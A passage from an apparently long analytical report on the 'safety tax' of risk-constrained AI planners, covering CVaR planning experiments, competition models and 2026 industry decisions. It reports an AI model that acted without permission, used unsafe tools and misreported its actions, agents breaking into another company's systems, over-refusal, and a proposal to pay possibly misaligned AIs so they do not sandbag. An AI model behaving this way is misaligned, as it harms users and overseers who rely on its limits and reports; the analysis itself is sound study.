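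On LightDark, the ordinary planner's mean score is about 80 points below those of both cautious versions, even though it is the one designed to maximize the mean. A perfect planner for the mean could not have a lower mean than a cautious one, so, sampling noise aside, the ordinary planner's approximation loss on this task must be at least that large. One possible explanation is that a four-second search often underestimates the danger of a contact that has a one-in-ten chance of losing 400 points, and that exaggerating the danger corrects the error.

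How the researchers tuned the planners may also have contributed. For each planner and task, they chose the settings, such as search depth, that minimized the sum of per-step CVaR costs. They describe this as a way to keep the comparison fair, and it is fair for judging which planner is safest. But to measure the safety tax, they should have chosen the ordinary planner's settings to optimize its mean total, and it might then have earned more.

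LaserTag looks more like a real trade-off. Each step in one of its dangerous areas gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 otherwise, which averages zero. The ordinary planner therefore gains nothing on average by avoiding these areas, and POMCPOW spent about four steps per episode in them. With CVaR of the immediate cost, it almost never entered them. Its mean total fell by about 3 points, while its average in the worst tenth of episodes improved by about 72. That mostly looks worthwhile for anyone who worries about accidents.

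In Push, where the route to the goal runs close to the obstacle, the planner with CVaR of the immediate cost reached the goal in 33% of episodes, compared with 64% for the ordinary planner. Pariente and Indelman attribute the gap to the level of caution and not to a failure of the planner, which in this report's terms would make it value forgone. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody calculated how often a perfect planner with the same objective would reach the goal. Some of the gap could be approximation loss.

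PacMan shows a different kind of overhead, which comes from using a risk measure that doesn't quite match what the designer cares about. With PFT-DPW, using CVaR of the immediate cost lowered the mean total reward from −5.2 to −14.3. The agent collided with ghosts less often, 0.53 times per episode instead of 0.73, but its total reward in the worst tenth of episodes barely improved, from −43.0 to −42.7.

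### What the equal time limits reveal

All the planners had the same four seconds, so the experiment doesn't show how long a cautious planner would need to match an ordinary one. Two smaller tests by Pariente and Indelman come closer to measuring the computation alone.

One of them sets the fraction of bad outcomes to 100%, which makes CVaR the average. The cautious version of PFT-DPW then has the same objective as the ordinary one, so the value forgone is zero. If the additional bookkeeping took up much of the four seconds, the cautious version would have done worse. It averaged a cost of 109.9 in LightDark, compared with 107.3 for the ordinary version, and 13.6 in LaserTag, compared with 14.6. The difference in LightDark is within the margin of error. For this method, the bookkeeping therefore seems to have almost no effect on performance. The test doesn't show whether a planner needs a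 longer search when it has to focus on the worst 10%, which is where any real hardness would appear.

The other test varied the number of particles from 50 to 500. In LaserTag, both versions did worse with 500 particles, probably because tracking them left less time to search. This suggests that the four-second limit affected the results. With a much longer limit, even a large overhead might have had no visible effect.

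With the settings that worked best, the planner using CVaR of the immediate cost searched less deeply than its ordinary counterpart in six of eight cases. In LightDark, for example, POMCPOW looked up to 15 steps ahead in its ordinary version and only 2 in its cautious one. Iterated CVaR also searched less deeply in six of eight cases. This could mean that the dangers in these tasks are close by, so cautious planners don't have to look far. It could also mean that cautious planners need more simulations at each step to estimate the tail, and have to give up depth to run them. In that case, there would be a substantial overhead that doesn't show up as extra planning time because the time limits were equal. The tuning used only ten episodes per trial, so the depths may also be partly due to luck.

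### Speeding up risk calculations

If a risk calculation is slow, a planner may be able to use a simpler model of the world. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, do this for the CVaR of total cost. They replace a model of the agent's sensors that mixes several bell curves with a single bell curve, then calculate upper and lower bounds on the CVaR under the original model.

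The upper bound assumes that the simple model missed the worst possible outcomes. Let α be the fraction of bad outcomes and ε the largest error in the simple model's probabilities. If ε is smaller than α, then

CVaR at level α ≤ (ε/α) · worst cost + (1 − ε/α) · simple CVaR at level α − ε

Suppose α is 20%, ε is 5%, the worst possible cost is 100, and the simple model gives a CVaR of 40 at the 15% level. The true CVaR is then at most 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55. If another plan's true CVaR is at least 60, the planner can discard that plan without running the slower model.

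Using a simplified sensor model instead of the full one made the risk calculation about 21 times faster in LightDark, 9 times faster in LaserTag and 8 times faster in Push. The bounds also separated a safe path from a dangerous one in each task. But these figures compare two versions of the same risk calculation, not a cautious planner with one that ignores risk. A risk-neutral planner can use simplified models too, and other researchers have already developed methods for that. The results therefore show that risk calculations can be made much faster, but not that a cautious agent would catch up with a risk-neutral rival that also used a simplified model.

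The planner is also faster partly because its bounds are less certain. In LaserTag, the estimated error of the simple model was above 50%, and α was 50%. The formula then gives no useful bound, so the planner falls back on the highest and lowest costs that came up in its simulations. With an error that large, the paper's theorem guarantees each bound with a probability of only about 45%. The bounds still ranked the two paths correctly, but the test compared only one safe path with one dangerous one, so it is weak evidence that the bounds would work in difficult cases.

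### Trained control policies

Many working agents do little or no planning when they act. A neural network trained beforehand maps what the agent observes to an action in a single pass, so a safety constraint has almost no effect on how long each decision takes. If the constraint makes the problem harder, training takes longer or the policy is worse.

Pariente and Indelman include one such network in their tests, a policy for LightDark trained with a method called BetaZero. The network chooses quickly, but checking how risky its choices are still requires simulating many possible futures. The simpler sensor model made that check about five times faster, whether it used 100 or 1,000 simulations and whether they covered 4 or 12 steps. A trained agent that checks its own risk while it operates would have to run such simulations at every step, but a designer who checks the policy only before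 deployment would need to do so only once.

The rewards of constrained and unconstrained policies are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) illustrates this with Safety Gym, an early benchmark in which simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Agents trained only for reward earned more than agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier, because they ran through the hazards whenever that was quicker. The agents trained with a multiplier mostly came close to the cost limit.

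Part of that difference is value forgone, because a robot that has to go around a hazard takes longer even with a perfect policy. Suppose an unconstrained robot earns 20 and a constrained one earns 12. If the best permitted policy earns 13, then 7 of the 8 lost points are value forgone and only 1 is approximation loss. If the best permitted policy earns 19, the proportions are reversed, and better training could recover almost everything. A benchmark that reports only 20 and 12 can't distinguish these cases. (The unconstrained policy may itself be far from optimal, as the ordinary planner was in LightDark, which makes the comparison less certain still.)

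### Language models

The hardness theorems apply even less directly to language models. A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for a text of a given length, the computation per token is the same whether or not its developers trained it to be safe. The model doesn't solve a constrained planning problem from scratch for each question, so if a question contained an NP-hard problem, the model would give a worse answer rather than run for centuries.

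The safety tax would therefore appear as lower accuracy, more tokens or more refusals. Of these, extra tokens most resemble planning overhead. If a safe model needs 1,300 reasoning tokens to match the accuracy its counterpart reaches with 1,000, its tax is 30% on Leike's proposed scale. When a model refuses a request that its rules forbid, its developer has deliberately given up the value of fulfilling it. But refusing a harmless request that merely resembles a forbidden one is an error and should be counted as approximation loss.

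Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training made large reasoning models less willing to help with harmful requests but also worse at reasoning problems. The additional training probably disturbed skills the models already had. If so, better training data or a better training method could reduce the loss, whereas neither could remove overhead that follows from a hardness theorem. The models weren't giving up accuracy to obey a safety rule, since no such rule forbids the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The loss also isn't evidence that safe planning is hard, because the problem has the same solution for a safe model and an unsafe one, and finding it is equally difficult for both.

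The same distinction matters for training a model to be risk-averse, as Forethought proposes. Such a model might learn to prefer a safe payment in the kinds of choices it saw in training but gamble in unfamiliar ones. It might also become too cautious in ordinary work. Either would make the proposal less attractive, but both are failures to learn the intended preference. To find out whether risk aversion makes choices harder to calculate, a designer would have to measure how much reasoning the model needs to apply the preference in cases where it has clearly learned it.

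### An experiment that would isolate the overhead

None of these studies measures computation alone while holding both the task and the value forgone fixed, except in the special case where CVaR equals the average. Doing so would require a different experimental design but no new technology.

The researchers would start with tasks small enough to solve exactly, so that they knew the best possible reward with and without the constraint. The difference between these rewards is the value forgone, which the overhead excludes. They would then run a good heuristic planner on both versions of each task with a range of time limits, perhaps from a hundredth of a second to several minutes, and score each result as a share of the best possible reward for that version. The overhead is the time the planner needs to reach a given share with the constraint, divided by the time it needs to reach the same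 share without it.

In the delivery example with an anytime budget of one collision, the best unconstrained policy earns 20 and the best permitted policy earns 19.4. A score of 95% of the best reward is therefore 19 for the unconstrained robot and 18.43 for the constrained one. If the unconstrained planner reaches its score in one second and the constrained planner takes three, the overhead is 200%, although the rule itself lowers the best possible reward by only 3%. A plan that exceeds the collision budget counts as a failure, however much it earns.

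The result would be easier to interpret if each planner's settings were tuned for its own objective, unlike in the tests above. A third planner should do all the computation for a constraint that never binds, such as a budget of 1,000 collisions, to show how much of the overhead is bookkeeping. The limits should also force difficult choices, unlike the budget in McMahan and Zhu's longer tests.

How the overhead grows would be more informative than its size on any one task. The theorems predict trouble when an agent has many separate limits or has to track quantities very precisely. So the researchers would add limits one at a time and measure the overhead after each. If it rose from 20% with one limit to 40% with two and 60% with three, a designer could probably ignore the theorems. If it rose from a factor of 2 to 10 and then 100, worst-case hardness would be occurring in practice. For tasks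 too large to solve exactly, the researchers could build the environment around a known best plan, or use the best result from a very long run as an estimate of the best plan's result.

A version for language models would use problems whose best answer breaks no rule, so a perfectly safe model could still give the best answer. The researchers would train two copies of a model, one with additional safety training and the other with an equal amount of unrelated training, because any further training can disturb a model's existing skills. They would then measure how many tokens each copy needs to reach the same accuracy. A second set of problems would include a real constraint, such as planning a trip within a fixed budget or dividing jobs between machines with limited capacity. If the overhead appeared only in the second set, it would come from the constraint. If it was just as large in the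 first set, the hardness of planning could not be the cause.

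## When a planning overhead would lose a competition

Suppose the experiment just described showed that safe planners need twice as much computation as their rivals to find equally good plans. Whether they would lose business depends on how much of the product's cost is planning computation. Doubling that computation would make a delivery only 1% more expensive if it accounts for 1% of the cost, but almost twice as expensive if it accounts for nearly all of it. A developer who expects to fall behind may also drop the constraint before customers have compared the products.

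### Why developers might drop a constraint

Pessimists point out that most safety measures involve a tradeoff between safety and capability. Another month of testing delays the next system. A person who approves every action slows the agent down and blocks good plans that the person doesn't understand. An agent with money and open internet access can do more good and more harm. It is hard to see how a designer could avoid such tradeoffs altogether, since the best permitted plan can never earn more than the best plan overall. A damage budget involves the same tradeoff. Raising it lets the agent earn more, and removing it also removes the planning overhead.

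The worry is that some developers will choose capability over safety. Some are more optimistic about accidents than others, or more desperate to solve a problem quickly, and none would bear all the harm from a large enough disaster. On this view, a few such developers could be enough for things to go badly, even if safe agents don't lose everywhere.

A small overhead makes this less likely, for the same reason that fewer people evade a 0.1% tax than an 80% one. Enforcement also matters, and it is easier if outsiders can check how risk-averse or constrained an agent is. Anytime constraints are harder to plan for than limits on average cost, but they may be easier to enforce. An inspector who finds a single run over budget has proved that an agent broke an anytime constraint, but would need records of many runs to show that its average cost was too high.

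Developers may also choose safety measures for reasons other than how much usefulness they sacrifice. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contrasts two situations. A developer who takes the risks seriously but has a competitor close behind will adopt whatever reduces risk most for a given loss of usefulness, so a faster constrained planner would directly lead to more safety. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will adopt whatever satisfies those groups. This developer may choose a rule that outsiders can understand and verify, even if another rule would sacrifice less usefulness.

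### A race between firms

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this kind of pressure mathematically. Several firms race to develop an AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is the firm's performance and s is its safety, measured as the odds that it does not cause a disaster (s = 4 means an 80% chance of no disaster). Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power it uses for each. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how strongly performance and safety respond to more of it.

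The number θ describes the trade-off between performance and safety. If θ is positive, better-performing systems are harder to make safe. It can be negative if only safe systems do well in the market, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may be an example.

Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every firm. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for equilibria, in which no firm could do better by changing its spending while the others kept theirs the same.

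The model doesn't include a planning overhead, but its formulas show how one would affect a firm's chance of winning. Suppose two firms spend the same amount on performance, and one needs twice as much computation to get the same result. If β is 0.5, its performance is 71% of its rival's, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%. A tenfold overhead would reduce that chance to 24%. If β is 0.1, so that extra computation adds little performance for either firm, a twofold overhead only reduces the chance to 48%.

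The rule for winning matters at least as much. In the model, each firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a slightly weaker firm still wins almost half the time. If the better performer always won, a firm with a 1% overhead would lose every race against an otherwise equal firm. A market whose customers have varied needs is probably closer to the model's rule, while a bid for a single contract, or a race between trading firms to act on the same news, is closer to one where the better performer always wins.

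Jensen and colleagues also find that, with identical firms, cheaper computing power reduces the chance of a safe outcome if θ is greater than α/β. This is because multiplying a firm's spending on both safety and performance by c multiplies its safety odds, s, by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, a firm that spends four times as much on each doubles its safety odds if θ is 0, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and halves them if θ is 2. Falling prices make a safe planner cheaper to run, but they may not make a safe outcome more likely, because firms may spend the savings on performance.

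Subsidizing the more careful firm doesn't always improve safety either. A very large subsidy to one firm makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But subsidizing a firm that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, partly because the rival may spend less on safety to keep up. A modest reduction in a safe firm's planning overhead might have a similar effect, though the model doesn't cover this case.

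Jensen and colleagues checked these findings for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them, because the equations were too complicated to solve in general. The model also covers a single race that no firm can leave, so it can't show when an overhead would drive a safe firm out of business.

### What buyers pay for

The opposing argument is that agents can lose capabilities without losing customers. A language model that has only been pretrained can produce a much wider range of text than one trained to follow instructions, but most customers prefer the narrower model because more of its output is useful. Similarly, nobody today would pay extra for an agent that plans a billion years ahead, so limiting an agent's planning horizon needn't hurt sales.

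A constraint can even be worth more to a buyer than it costs. The delivery robot's anytime budget lowers its average earnings from 20 to 19.4 per shift, but prevents a second collision in one shift out of a hundred. If a second collision costs the operator more than 60, the constrained robot is the better purchase. But if the collision injures a passer-by and the operator doesn't have to pay, the operator has no financial reason to prefer the constrained robot. Buyers may therefore pay for constraints that protect them but not for those that protect everyone else, unless the law makes somebody liable.

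Some AI researchers go further and argue that the safety tax can be negative. Their main example is training on human ratings of a model's answers, which made language models less harmful and more useful. Developers adopted it because it made better products. The usual objection is that a rival could apply the same method and ask raters only about usefulness. The safe model still has a small safety tax compared with that rival, just as a safe planner loses its advantage once rivals copy its shortcuts. This objection is right by definition, but in an actual market it may be enough for the safe product to be better than the ones on sale.

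Optimists also argue that small handicaps are fatal only in very efficient markets, and that a few large companies with little competition could carry an overhead for years. This argument was more convincing in early 2023 than it is now. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers. OpenAI claimed that its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Companies evidently compete on the cost of achieving a given performance, which a planning overhead would raise. But if OpenAI's claim is accurate, the market also has room for leading products with very different costs.

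### Paying a cautious AI to take its employer's risks

Risk-averse AIs raise a separate commercial problem, since employers often want workers who will take a good gamble. Forethought proposes a payment scheme, like the earlier one with dollars and points, that makes a cautious AI risk-neutral about its work. Forethought compares this to hedge funds. Most traders are cautious with their own wealth, so funds design salaries and bonuses to encourage trades closer to risk-neutral.

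The comparison makes the idea plausible but also shows how easily a scheme can go wrong. Suppose a trader receives 10% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss. A bet with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 120 loses the fund 10 on average, but the trader gets either 10 or nothing, so even a very cautious trader would accept it.

A risk-averse AI might also stop making an effort as it gets richer, because each extra dollar adds less utility. Forethought answers that these utilities describe only which gambles the AI prefers. Rich people work less for an extra dollar because they would rather avoid the effort, and developers can probably train AIs that don't mind effort.

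Payment could even make a misaligned AI more useful, by giving it a reason not to underperform on purpose. In Forethought's example, completing a safety-related task would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-averse AI would do the task for $1.99, while a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe in return.

The wages themselves would add little cost if set at the minimum needed to prevent a rebellion. Forethought calculates that this minimum is about 10 cents a day, or roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. However, it recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error. A hundred times the minimum would be about 10% of the price, and a thousand times would be the whole price. Forethought notes that an aligned AI would probably spend the money on things people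 value anyway. The case rests on economic theory and the behaviour of human employees, so it is not yet known how trained models would respond to such incentives.

### When only some tasks carry the overhead

A large overhead can be affordable if it applies to few tasks. The search for a Lagrange multiplier runs the planner about twenty times. If an agent needs it for 1% of its tasks, and every task would otherwise take the same amount of computation, the total is

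0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19

or 19% more than without the constraint. If every task needed the search, the agent would require twenty times as much computation.

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) uses this point to challenge the usual competitive argument. Making 0.1% of an AI system's actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. Gooen suggests reserving expensive, well-tested agents for the few tasks that could cause a catastrophe, much as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account directly.

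This requires a reliable way to tell which tasks are dangerous without much computation. If the agent applied the twentyfold method to another 5% of tasks by mistake, the overhead would rise from 19% to 114%. The dangerous tasks may also be unusually large. If they make up 1% of the tasks but 10% of the computation, the overhead is 190%.

Gooen concedes that risk might be spread too widely for any of this to work, although he doesn't expect it. That is a serious possibility for planning. When a budget makes planning hard, it is often because the budget links many small decisions. A robot with a wear budget for the whole shift can't apply the budget only to its most dangerous jobs, because every job uses some of it. Planning would be much easier if the operator gave each job its own fixed allowance and planned the jobs separately, but the robot would lose reward whenever one job left part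 of its allowance unused and another needed more.

### An overhead as a delay

Another way to judge an overhead is to ask how long it takes for falling prices to make up for it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If an agent costs k times as much as its rival and prices fall by a factor of r each year, it reaches any given price later than the rival by

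12 · ln k / ln r months

| Cost compared with rival | Prices fall 10-fold a year | 5-fold | 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1 month | 1.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 34 months | 47 months |

A constant twofold overhead is therefore equivalent to being about four to five months behind. The right-hand column leaves out cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone reduce costs by about a factor of 3 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure of 3.22 for one set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Over that interval, a twofold overhead means a delay of 4 to 19 months, so the estimate of four to five months depends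 on prices continuing to fall as fast as they have.

The safe agent stays the same number of months behind its rival, because the rival also gets cheaper to run. That lag may hardly matter for an agent that sorts invoices, but it could determine whether an agent that looks for security flaws finds them before attackers do.

Developers who always want the most capable model can't wait for the overhead to get cheaper, either. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. If the price of a frontier task rises from $10 this year to $30 next year, an overhead that doubles the price also rises from $10 to $30.

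An overhead that grows exponentially with task size is much worse. Suppose the safe agent's relative cost doubles with every ten jobs it has to plan together, and customers' tasks double in size every year.

| Year | Jobs planned together | Cost compared with rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 times | 4–5 months |
| 1 | 20 | 4 times | 7–10 months |
| 2 | 40 | 16 times | 14–21 months |
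| 3 | 80 | 256 times | 29–41 months |

In the third year, the relative cost rises by a factor of 16 while prices fall by at most a factor of 10, so the delay grows by more than a year. The safe agent therefore loses ground even compared with where its rival used to be. If tasks grew by only ten jobs a year, the delay would increase by four or five months each year, and the safe agent would still improve while falling steadily further behind.

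The essay *safety tax functions* describes a more hopeful pattern, in which the safety tax changes as AI becomes more capable. The tax peaks while researchers are still working out how to make AI safe, then settles at a constant level once nothing important is left to discover. Better algorithms could lower a planning overhead too, but if ordinary tasks resembled the worst cases in the hardness proofs, the overhead would keep growing with task size.

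### What companies did in 2026

Several decisions by AI companies in 2026 show how developers weigh safety rules against competition, although none of them depended on the hardness of planning.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

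This supports the pessimists, because a company that presents itself as unusually careful made its restraint depend on its competitive position. In terms of the table, a developer with that attitude might accept a twofold overhead if it were a year ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. But a pause is about the most expensive safety measure possible, so the revision is weak evidence about whether a developer would give up a constraint that adds 20% to its costs.

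In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything related to safety and alignment, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

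The trade-off here is between persistence and obedience. An agent can ask before using an outside tool without solving a hard optimization problem, so the failure came from what the model had learned to do. The trade-off was still real, and OpenAI gave up a launch rather than sell a more capable agent that broke its limits. That is evidence against the simplest version of the pessimists' case, in which the more capable system always reaches the market first.

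It is less clear who was rewarding OpenAI for its caution. Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, since it may harm them. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fear of another scandal or of regulation may have mattered more than customer demand.

The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg, the company said that the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets followed users' directions more closely. That suggests customers value work that follows their instructions, but a correctly formatted spreadsheet is not evidence that the agent stays within its authority while making it.

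On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a six-week delay is equivalent to an overhead of roughly 20% to 30%, so at least one leading company was willing to accept a one-time handicap of about that size.

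Investors didn't seem to mind. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as Anthropic proposed new laws for the whole industry on the same day.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says that new employees often choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals become more interested in the practice when they hear this. If so, a developer can recover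 part of a safety tax through recruitment, an effect that Jensen and colleagues leave out of their model.

Parekh reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself before using a new model to help build the next one, while Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company. A developer that accepts a much longer delay when its rivals face the same one is behaving much as the pessimists would predict. A law would remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting only among the companies it covers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.
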